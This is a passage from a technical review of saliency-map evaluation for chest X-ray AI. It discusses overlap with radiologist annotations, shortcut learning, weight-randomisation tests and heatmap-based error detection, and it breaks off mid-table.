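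Oedema has no row of its own because there were only three cases, but its values can be worked out from the other rows. In those three cases, the image must have had roughly a quarter of the weight and the text about two thirds. The single miss among the 24 must have been an oedema case, since every non-oedema case was a hit.

In one oedema case, for example, the classifier gave a probability of 0.977. LEMON gave the word "edema" in the clinical text a weight of 29.66, the next word, "followup", a weight of 0.18, and the vital signs no weight. Qin and colleagues describe the evidence in the image as comparatively diffuse. They present the case as a success for LEMON because it revealed that the text dominated, which seems right. But because the text dominated, one can learn very little from the overlap between heatmap and ellipse about why the classifier predicted oedema.

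Text contributes to the classifier's accuracy. When Sloan and colleagues tested the full version of CaMCheX, images alone gave an AUROC of 0.859. Adding the clinical indications raised it to 0.903, and adding vital signs raised it to 0.916. The indications alone reached 0.745. They came from the same radiology reports as the training labels. If a doctor requests an X-ray to follow up oedema, the report is likely to mention oedema, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from the request.

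Qin and colleagues rescale every heatmap before scoring it, so a map gets the same overlap scores whether the image had 83% of the weight or 1%. The 0.7 probability cut-off may make this worse, because a strong hint in the text can lift a finding above it when the image shows little. The image heatmap is then tested on that case.

The weight shares only partly solve the problem, because they count evidence against a finding as well as evidence for it. They also depend on how the weights are scaled within each kind of input, which Qin and colleagues list as something to improve. Running the classifier again with the text blanked out would be a more direct check. CaMCheX already accepts placeholders for missing text and vital signs, so this takes one extra run per case. If the probability of oedema then fell from 0.977 to 0.3, the case would not belong in a test of whether the heatmap shows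 what the classifier used in the image.

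## What overlap shows about the model and about the saliency method

Even when a classifier relies only on the image, an overlap score depends on both the classifier and the saliency method, so a poor score doesn't show which is at fault. The CheXlocalize team illustrated this with a thought experiment involving two classifiers and two saliency methods. Both classifiers have perfect AUROCs, but one relies on the finding and the other on a confounder elsewhere in the image. One saliency method correctly shows what a classifier relies on, and the other doesn't.

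Three of the four pairings of classifier and saliency method give a poor overlap score. The classifier may be bad and the method faithful, so the heatmap reveals the problem, as people want it to. The chest X-ray classifier may instead be good but misrepresented by an unfaithful method, which the team call the nightmare scenario because someone could then reject a model that works. Or both may be bad. The team conclude that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to tell from the score which case applies. They advise against using saliency methods to judge which part of the image a classifier relies on.

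The problem is slightly worse than that, because the fourth pairing can also score badly and all four can score well.

| Classifier relies on | Saliency method | How the score can be low | How the score can be high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Faithful | The evidence lies outside the mark, such as the ribs in cardiomegaly | The heat is on the finding |
| The finding | Unfaithful | The method puts heat elsewhere | The method highlights conspicuous anatomy that overlaps the mark |
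| A shortcut | Faithful | The heat is on the shortcut | The shortcut lies inside the mark |
| A shortcut | Unfaithful | The method puts heat on some other irrelevant area | The method highlights conspicuous anatomy that overlaps the mark |

Shortcuts sometimes lie inside the area the radiologist marked. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains as a known shortcut in pneumothorax classification, and these drains can run through the marked area.

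If two saliency methods score differently on the same network and images, the difference can't be due to the network. Comparing two networks using the same saliency method is less informative. When Grad-CAM's hit rates differed between two classifiers, Chapagai and colleagues had to test two more saliency methods before they could attribute the difference to Grad-CAM rather than to one of the classifiers.

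### Retraining a network to change its score

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how far the score can move when the saliency method stays the same. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, then fine-tuned it on the CheXlocalize test images with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert H(x) - M(x)\rVert^2$$

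Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $H(x)$ is the heatmap for image $x$ with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' mask. The extra term is small when the heat covers the mask and nothing outside it. They replaced $M(x)$ with $1 - M(x)$ to push the heat out of the mask instead. They then scored Grad-CAM on the CheXlocalize validation images, which they had not used for fine-tuning.

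| Network | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Heat pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heat pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 93% with one network and 0% with the other, although both networks had the same AUC. So Grad-CAM alone can't explain either hit rate, and a good AUC doesn't imply good overlap.

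Comparing saliency maps with human marks evaluates the model and the saliency method together. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly evaluate the model, but that goes a little too far, since the seven saliency methods in CheXlocalize scored differently on a single network.

It's tempting to read the result as two networks that use different parts of the film. The experiment doesn't show this, and the arithmetic of Grad-CAM suggests why it needn't be true. Because a DenseNet averages its feature maps before a single linear layer, the raw score for a finding is a constant plus the sum of the Grad-CAM map, before the method sets negative values to zero:

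$$y = b + \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}$$

The probability depends only on the total heat across the cells, so four cells with heats of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same score as four cells with heats of 0, 0, 0 and 4. In a deep network, each cell in the last layer can draw on a large part of the image, so the network can learn to represent evidence from one place in a cell at another. The fine-tuned networks may have learned to use different evidence, or only to represent the same evidence in different cells. Covering the finding and rerunning both networks would help to distinguish these explanations.

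The strength of the effect varied when Baniecki and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three network architectures and four other saliency methods. The share of heat inside the mask differed between the aligned and misaligned networks by 0.174 at most, and by almost nothing for layer-wise relevance propagation. The fine-tuning also reduced accuracy in some cases. For Integrated Gradients on a DenseNet without pre-training, average AUC was 0.759 when they pushed the heat into the masks and 0.605 when they pushed it out.

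### Training networks to match the annotations

Baniecki and colleagues changed the overlap to expose a weakness. Others do it to improve the classifier. In the work on explanation-aware learning described earlier, Faruqui and Dubey add a penalty for Grad-CAM heat outside the radiologists' boxes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\sum \hat H^{+} M}{\sum \hat H^{+}}\right)$$

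where $\hat H^{+}$ is 1 for the hottest pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is top-saliency precision, which they also use to evaluate the result.

When a network has been trained on a score, a high score on new patients shows that the training generalised. It is only weak evidence that the network relies on the finding, because the network may only have learned to make its saliency map highlight the right cells. Faruqui and Dubey call the gain better "spatial faithfulness", but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is a gain in plausibility.

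As $\alpha$ rose from 0.25 to 1, top-saliency precision fell, even though the penalty is exactly one minus that precision and should have pushed it up. The share of all heat inside the boxes rose. The likely reason is the formula's hard cut. A tiny change in the network's weights alters the heat but usually not which pixels pass the cut, so the formula as written gives training almost no gradient. The code probably weighted pixels by their heat, which would reward a larger share of heat inside the boxes but not higher top-saliency precision. Median test accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy drifted down with stronger penalties and varied more between runs.

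A fairer test of such a network would use measures that the penalty didn't target, such as maps from a different kind of saliency method, the effect of covering the finding on the network's prediction, or accuracy at another hospital. An older study with planted shortcuts, discussed below, allows two of these comparisons.

### Randomising the weights

The opposite problem is a heatmap that scores well regardless of what the network has learned. Arun and colleagues tested for this by randomising a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned about pneumothorax or pneumonia remained, so a faithful heatmap should have changed completely.

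They measured the change with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity. The pass mark was the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network. A saliency method passed if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's film would.

Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and their combination passed on both datasets. The other five methods failed for pneumothorax, and two of the eight failed for pneumonia. XRAI, which had the highest localisation scores on both datasets, failed on both. XRAI builds its map from regions segmented from the image itself, and those regions stay the same when the weights change, which probably explains much of the failure.

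The pass mark is easier to reach for some methods than for others. If a method produces a similar smooth blob on every film, the SSIM between patients is high, so a small change is enough to pass. Grad-CAM may have benefited from this.

XRAI also gave the most similar maps when Arun and colleagues trained the same architecture twice. Its SSIM was 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for smoothed gradients. They count this as a strength, but a map that depends little on the weights will be repeatable for that reason alone.

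In the same study, the team also compared the overlap achieved by maps from the trained and randomised networks, using pixel average precision. For pneumonia, the trained network's maps scored significantly higher with only four of the eight methods: plain gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM combined with Guided Backpropagation, and XRAI. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation showed no significant difference, and with smoothed gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients the randomised network scored significantly higher. So for half the methods, what the network had learned did not measurably improve overlap on pneumonia.

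The two tests disagree about individual methods. XRAI failed on SSIM, but its localisation got worse without the trained weights, so its maps contain some information about the classifier. Guided Backpropagation passed on SSIM, but training did not improve its localisation of pneumonia. The difference in overlap between the trained and the randomised network is more useful than the overlap score alone, and computing it requires no new annotations. It still can't show that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and misrepresent how the network uses them.

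In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) kept the network fixed, made subtle changes to the image, and measured how closely changes in the heatmap tracked changes in the prediction. They call this measure prediction-saliency correlation. One version tests sensitivity, or whether the map changes when the prediction does, and another tests robustness, or whether the map stays stable when the prediction does. On 191,229 CheXpert radiographs, the best of seven saliency methods reached a correlation of 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25).

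They also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its internals. They lowered its AUROC by 8.6% by altering the radiographs, without affecting its heatmaps. An overlap score would have missed the decline because neither the heatmaps nor the radiologists' annotations had changed. Two radiologists who read 270 pairs of radiographs identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

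The team designed these changes to expose weaknesses, so ordinary variation between films might less often change the prediction without changing the map. Still, accuracy fell here while the heat stayed the same, which complements the fine-tuning experiment, where Baniecki and colleagues moved the heat without changing accuracy.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid having to infer what a classifier relies on by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with artificial images containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. Each image also had a small box in one of the bottom corners. In the training images, the box's corner always matched the right answer, and in the test images they swapped the corners. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got every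 test image wrong. When they trained networks to ignore everything outside the crosses, IoU and AUC rose together.

They then planted shortcuts in real radiographs. One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the positive cases came from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 10% from NIH, and they reversed these proportions in the test set. Another task was to detect pneumonia in RSNA images. In the training set, 90% of the positive cases had the same view, with the X-ray beam passing either from front to back or from back to front, and they again reversed the proportions for testing.

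The study compared ordinary training with several methods that use masks. "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features for the full image and for the shuffled one. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart and the main network to fool it. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with IoU computed from Integrated Gradients maps.

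| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted shortcut, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut, ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Shortcut, ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Shortcut, adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut, GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

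The AUC of 0.20 is below chance because the network followed the view, which now pointed to the wrong answer.

The IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the mask, because the team kept as many of the hottest pixels as the mask contained. For pneumonia boxes covering 7% of the film, a random selection of that size has an expected IoU of about 0.04, so an IoU of 0.05 is close to chance. For the enlarged heart, the mask was a large circle that left out only the edges of the film. If it covered half the image, a random selection would score about 0.33. The IoU in that task measures whether the heat avoids the edges and gives little information about the heart.

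The first two rows show that the planted shortcut lowered overlap, as it also did with plain gradients and with occlusion, in both tasks. But among the networks trained with the shortcut present, overlap did not reliably indicate which ones had overcome it. ActDiff raised the pneumonia AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had four times ActDiff's IoU but classified no better than chance, so a developer choosing by overlap would have picked the worse classifier. With plain gradients, GradMask's IoU was 0.17, the same as that of the ordinary network with no planted shortcut, whose AUC was 0.76.

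GradMask also helps in judging annotation-guided training, because it penalises gradients and the team scored it with both gradients and occlusion, which doesn't use them. For an enlarged heart, IoU rose from 0.40 to 0.57 with gradients and from 0.41 to 0.50 with occlusion, so some of the improvement carried over to an independent method. For pneumonia, IoU rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with gradients but stayed at 0.08 with occlusion, so the training seems to have changed the gradients without changing which areas mattered to the output.

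Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A hospital's equipment or the direction of the beam affects the appearance of the whole film, including the area inside the mask, so a network can use the shortcut while its saliency map highlights only the lungs. They are cautious about how widely this applies, because their samples were small and their training and test data differed greatly. I think that caution applies mostly to the size of the effect, since a single network that does no better than guessing, despite clean-looking heatmaps, is enough to show that good overlap can't rule out a shortcut.

 

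Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that their models relied on them. The explanations they tested did not reliably reveal an artefact that the user didn't already know about, especially one with no visible location, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also highlighted artefacts that a model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly defends explanations. It measures how much information they contain about a model's reliance on a planted artefact, and finds a significant amount even when nobody knows the artefact in advance. Both results can hold, because a statistical test can extract information that a person looking at the map may not see.

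Some shortcuts on chest films are invisible in this way. Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can predict a patient's sex from images in which people can't see it. Someone who inspects heatmaps for a suspicious object won't find this kind of shortcut.

### Editing the image to find what matters

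Vision-language models that answer written questions about an image raise the same problem. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to settle the model's side of it before scoring any heatmaps. They took boxed findings from three datasets and asked six models whether each finding was present. For each model, they kept only the cases that passed three checks:

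- The model answered correctly.
- The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from inside the box.
- The answer stayed the same when the editor altered everything outside the box.

At most about a third of the correct answers passed all three checks in any combination of model and dataset. On ImaGenome, a dataset built on MIMIC-CXR, the medical model MedGemma-4B answered 58% of questions correctly, but only 20% passed all three checks. The general-purpose Gemma3-4B answered 85% correctly, and 3% passed.

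Part of the reason may be that every question was about an abnormality that was present, so the right answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would be right every time and never change its answer. Failing a check also doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The editor may leave traces of the finding, and Xiong and colleagues note that the checks can exclude cases that depend on the whole film, such as the ratio of heart to chest width.

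In the remaining cases, the box has been shown to affect the model's answer, so poor overlap is mainly evidence against the saliency method. The table gives mean IoU for some of the 11 existing methods and for MedFocus, the team's own method. MedFocus blanks out one anatomical region, or one predefined group of regions, at a time and selects the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer.

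| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.392 | 0.077 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.345 | 0.085 | 0.203 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| Occlusion | 0.222 | 0.136 | 0.206 |
| MedFocus | 0.543 | 0.149 | 0.330 |

Gradient-weighted attention has a respectable IoU, but it seems to have marked nearly the whole film, since its regions contained at least 99.9% of the boxes' area on all three datasets. If so, its IoU is roughly the average share of the film that the boxes cover. Grad-CAM had a lower IoU than this on two of the three datasets. When the team tuned the thresholds of three methods on separate images, their average IoUs rose to between 0.25 and 0.26, which is about what gradient-weighted attention averages over the same cases (0.26).

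MedFocus matches ImaGenome's boxes better than occlusion does, probably in part because its candidates are ImaGenome's own anatomical regions. Its lead is narrow on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are smaller.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured which parts of a radiograph affect the model's answer without relying on a bounding box. They covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting causal map with the model's attention map by rank correlation.

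One study tested an ordinary MedGemma-4B and versions fine-tuned to give consistent answers to reworded questions. Full fine-tuning raised the attention map's hit rate on CheXlocalize from 7.2% to 42.9%, above the 37.5% that Grad-CAM reached on one of the two chest X-ray classifiers used as positive controls. On PadChest images, however, the attention maps agreed slightly less with the causal map from the occlusion test, with the correlation going from −0.098 to −0.168.

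The two measurements come from different datasets, and the correlations are weak. On VinDr-CXR they were positive, at about 0.06. Covering a patch with grey also creates an image unlike any real radiograph. Still, these results give no evidence that a higher hit rate brought the maps closer to the image regions that affected the model's answers.

A positive correlation can also mislead. LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a correlation of 0.137 between its attention and its causal map. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the causal map was almost empty.

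### When localisation and faithfulness disagree

Qiu found a similar conflict in ordinary chest X-ray classifiers. Qiu combined a class activation map with a map of unusual patches, which improved strict overlap on both ChestX-ray14 and CheXlocalize when box sizes were matched. But the combined map was less faithful than class activation mapping or Grad-CAM, judged by how well each agreed with the effect of covering patches.

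The map of unusual patches comes from a separate network that the classifier never uses. It can help to locate an abnormality, but it doesn't show why the classifier predicted one. The map may therefore be useful in a tool that only has to show a radiologist where to look, but it's a poor basis for explaining the classifier.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, is a wider comparison of 11 saliency methods across three networks, using everyday photographs and ten medical datasets. The methods ranked differently on faithfulness, localisation and robustness. On a ResNet-50, occlusion scored well on localisation (0.624) but poorly on insertion (0.248), a faithfulness test that reveals the pixels with the highest saliency first and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. Smoothed gradients ranked first overall on the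 ResNet-50 but near the bottom on a vision transformer.

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues is weaker evidence about radiologists' marks than it first appears. They measured localisation by blurring an image, restoring the regions the saliency map scored highest, and checking whether the network recovered its prediction. This procedure uses no human marks and resembles a faithfulness test. They also left out both chest X-ray datasets in the collection. The benchmark does show that a method chosen on one network may be a poor choice on another, and that two reasonable tests of the same map can conflict.

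### Spotting gross shortcuts

The usual reply is that even an imprecise overlap measure can be useful, because a heatmap that highlights the corner of the film is a warning whatever its exact score. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a study of skin images, argues that heat on the lesion doesn't justify trusting the model, but heat on a clearly irrelevant area could be a reason to ignore the prediction. Some maps in that study highlighted the dark corners of the photographs.

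The asymmetry is reasonable, and a made-up example shows when it works. Suppose one classifier in ten relies on a shortcut. A low IoU occurs with 60% of those classifiers, but also with 30% of sound ones, because heatmaps are coarse and radiologists disagree. A low IoU then raises the probability of a shortcut only from 10% to 18%. If heat concentrated in a corner also occurs with 60% of the shortcut classifiers, but with only 2% of sound ones, it raises the probability to 77%. Corner heat is stronger evidence because sound classifiers rarely produce it, whereas many things can lower an IoU.

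Low overlap can reveal a shortcut that has a location, lies well away from the anatomy and is large enough for the heatmap to resolve, such as a metal marker or the edge of the film. The saliency method also has to depend on the trained weights, because otherwise heat in a corner may come from the image alone. It also helps to have a similar network without the shortcut for comparison. In the experiments by Viviano and colleagues, the planted shortcut lowered overlap relative to such a network, but an IoU of 0.33 on its own would not have raised suspicion.

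Because saliency maps also raise false alarms, a suspicious region needs a direct test, such as the marker swap that DeGrave and colleagues used.

The reply fails for shortcuts spread over the whole film, such as the view or the hospital's equipment, and for those inside the annotated region. Chest drains can be partly dealt with because CheXlocalize has separate outlines for support devices, including chest tubes. Researchers could score a pneumothorax heatmap against the tube as well as against the trapped air. If the heat followed the tube, they could edit the tube out of the image and check whether the model still predicted pneumothorax.

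## Whether overlap separates correct predictions from wrong ones

Hospitals that show heatmaps to clinicians hope that clinicians will recognise a wrong prediction when its heatmap is misplaced. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* that regulators have called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors.

A misplaced heatmap can warn of a wrong prediction only if wrong predictions have misplaced heatmaps more often than correct ones, and if the misplacement can be noticed without knowing the right answer. Localisation scores can't provide this warning because they all need a reference mask, and a radiologist who had already outlined the effusion wouldn't need the warning. A false positive has no finding to outline, so its overlap is zero wherever the heat falls. Overlap therefore seems to separate false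 positives from true ones only because the mask already shows whether the finding is present. A hospital needs a measure it can compute from the heatmap and radiograph alone, such as how strongly the heat is concentrated on the chest.

### Confidence and overlap

The CheXlocalize team found that Grad-CAM regions tended to overlap the radiologists' outlines better when the classifier gave the finding a higher probability. The Spearman rank correlation between probability and IoU was 0.285 over 2,365 cases (95% confidence interval 0.248 to 0.322), and 0.690 for pleural effusion alone. The team suggested that heatmaps may be safer as a decision aid when the model has made a positive prediction with high confidence.

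Part of this correlation comes from the scoring procedure. The team analysed the full dataset and blanked the heatmap region whenever the probability fell below a chosen cutoff. A blank region has an IoU of zero with any finding, so low confidence automatically produces low overlap. Suppose ten patients have effusions, the classifier gives each a different probability, and the cutoff blanks the five lowest. The other five heatmaps each have an IoU of 0.3. Among the heatmaps a doctor would see, confidence has no relation to overlap, yet the Spearman correlation over all ten patients is 0.87. False positives strengthen the correlation further, since their IoU is always zero and a reasonable classifier gives them lower probabilities than true positives on average.

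The team also correlated confidence with hits and misses, an analysis that involved no blanking and no false positives. The correlation was positive for only four of the ten findings. Hits are a coarser measure than IoU, so this analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but some of the 0.285 is probably due to the blanking.

Even a genuine correlation between overlap and correct predictions would be of limited use, because the hospital already has the model's predicted probability. To be useful, the heatmap has to reveal errors that the probability doesn't.

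### Wrong names for real abnormalities

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined which regions saliency maps highlight when a prediction is wrong. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for VinDr-CXR radiographs and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three readers agreed. The maps came from a DenseNet-121, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, and a transformer called Swin-B.

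Even on correct predictions, at most 0.153 of the heat lay inside the boxes, so the share could not be much lower on wrong ones.

Some false positives were "wrong-class" errors, in which the patient had an abnormality but the network gave it the wrong label. In these cases, the heat inside the boxes around the abnormality exceeded an analytic null (a chance level calculated from a formula) by 9.8% (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A doctor checking such a map would see heat on a real abnormality, next to an incorrect label.

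The tiny p-value shows that the excess is consistent, but it may not be large or specific to the abnormality. If the null is the box's share of the image area and the 9.8% is relative to it, a map that spread 55% of its heat evenly over a chest filling half the image would exceed the null by 10% in any box on the chest, without locating anything. Either way, the heat in these wrong predictions did not avoid the abnormal areas, as it would have to for the map to warn that a prediction was wrong.

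Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the heat still fell on the abnormality, and "blind" misses, where it didn't. The distinction could help a developer, because an attentive miss suggests that the network responded to the right area but misclassified it, while a blind miss suggests that it never detected the abnormality. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive. These included every missed case of cardiomegaly, but that is weak evidence because any map that is hottest in the middle of the chest will put heat on the heart.

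The maps also differed in how much they depended on training. When the team randomised the networks' weights, the DenseNet maps still had a correlation of 0.512 with the originals, which marginally failed the test. The correlations for the other two networks were 0.263 and −0.164. The study used a single dataset, and the team explained only the class with the highest prediction, which left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. The team concluded that overlap with boxes should not count as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

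### Concentration on the chest as an error detector

Chapagai and colleagues used their DenseNet and vision transformer to test whether heatmaps could detect individual errors, at NIH and at the new hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with a finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 per model. A model flagged a finding when the predicted probability exceeded a threshold tuned at NIH. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

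Their substitute for overlap was anatomical enrichment. For a heatmap $L$ on an image $\Omega$ with a thoracic region $R$,

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,\big/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

This is the ratio from earlier, the share of the heat that falls on the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. It equals 1 when the heat is spread evenly. The team obtained the chest region $R$ without a radiologist. They ran a segmentation network to outline the lungs and heart, enclosed both in one convex shape and enlarged it slightly. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

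If the chest fills the central 14 × 14 cells in the 400-cell example and contains all 100 warm cells, enrichment is 1/0.49 = 2.04. Moving all the heat to the opposite lung would not change it. If the four hottest cells were on a metal marker in the corner, as in the earlier variation, enrichment would fall only to 1.87, because those cells hold 12 of the 144 units of heat.

The team compared enrichment with the decision margin, which measures how far the probability $p$ is from the threshold $t$ on a log-odds scale:

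$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.30, a probability of 0.35 gives a margin of 0.23 and a probability of 0.90 gives 3.04. The absolute value of the margin serves as the model's confidence in its decision.

They scored each measure by its AUROC for detecting errors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also combined the margin with a second confidence signal, based on how little the probability changed when they mirrored the radiograph. They fitted this combination with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the other half and at the new hospitals. The last column of the table shows how much including enrichment changed the AUROC.

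| Model and site | Share of flags that were wrong | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 49% | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 63% | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

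At the training hospital, enrichment barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones for either model. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, so any benefit from adding enrichment to the confidence signals is too small to matter.

The margin itself is only modestly good at detecting errors. Keeping the half of the DenseNet's Hanoi flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, the same selection by enrichment raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

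### A relation that reversed between hospitals

Enrichment was clearly informative only for the DenseNet in Hanoi, but that is also where adding it reduced performance the most. At NIH, after accounting for the confidence signals, flags with more concentrated heat were slightly more likely to be wrong, so enrichment received a small negative weight in the fitted combination. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heat were more likely to be correct, so the weight had the wrong sign.

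For the DenseNet, error-detection AUROCs were also higher in Hanoi than at NIH with LIME maps (0.600 versus 0.496) and SHAP maps (0.556 versus 0.454), as they were with Grad-CAM. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to Grad-CAM.

Most of the separation between correct and wrong predictions probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a model flags 100 enlarged hearts, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 infiltrations, all with an enrichment of 1.4. Within each finding, enrichment cannot separate correct flags from wrong ones. If 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are correct, the pooled AUROC is still 0.70, because the heart flags have higher enrichment and are more often correct. At a hospital where 30 of the heart flags and 70 of the infiltration flags are correct, the pooled AUROC is 0.30.

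The results for single findings fit this explanation. Within a finding, the DenseNet's enrichment had a median error-detection AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Across all sites, enrichment detected errors better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for the DenseNet and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin did so in 14 of the 20 combinations for the DenseNet and 18 of the 23 for the transformer.

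Label quality may also contribute. Some "wrong" NIH flags are probably real findings that the report-searching software missed, and their saliency maps would look like those of correct flags. This would push every error detector's score towards 0.5 at NIH, though the margin still reached 0.646 there.

Re-estimating the weights with local labels made the weight on enrichment positive in Hanoi, but the gain was still only 0.009, and its confidence interval included zero. A hospital with enough local labels to re-estimate the weights could use those labels to retune the decision thresholds instead, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend.

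### Why the total heat adds nothing

The total heat in a DenseNet's heatmap isn't independent evidence for its prediction, because the raw score is a constant plus the sum of the Grad-CAM map before the method sets negative values to zero. A doctor who takes a lot of heat as support for a high probability is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

Only the position of the heat can add information beyond the margin, and enrichment depends on position. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin (between −0.15 and 0.15), so it could have supplied new information, but it didn't help separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive. The transformer doesn't average its features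 before the final layer, so the identity doesn't apply to it, but the result was the same with all three explanation methods.

### Missed findings

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the DenseNet did not flag but, contrary to what one might expect, heat was more concentrated for missed findings than for truly absent ones. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Reversing the score would change the Hanoi AUROC to 0.779.

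These are mostly near misses, in which the network found evidence in the right part of the film but not enough to cross the threshold. The attentive misses that Zain and colleagues describe may be similar. The margin alone detects near misses well, with AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.842, and adding enrichment with the weights fitted at NIH again improved detection by almost nothing. With weights refitted locally, the gains at Stanford were 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. This is the best result for heatmaps in the study, although the analysis was exploratory and refitting requires labelled cases from each hospital.

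When the model has not flagged a finding, concentrated heat is a reason to look again. A doctor who followed the usual rule, that heat on the chest supports the model's decision, would be misled in these cases.

### How far the null result reaches

Concentration on the chest is a crude proxy for overlap with a lesion, so the study doesn't rule out that a more specific measure could detect errors. One example is whether a second network classifies the hottest area as abnormal. Chapagai and colleagues mention disagreement between explanation methods as another possible measure.

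A radiologist can also notice things that enrichment doesn't capture, such as a heatmap highlighting a chest tube. The team did not test readers, so their results concern automatic monitoring. Experiments with clinicians would be needed to show whether people catch more errors when they see a heatmap.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct large test, a randomised survey of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models deliberately given a systematic bias. Half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

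| AI shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
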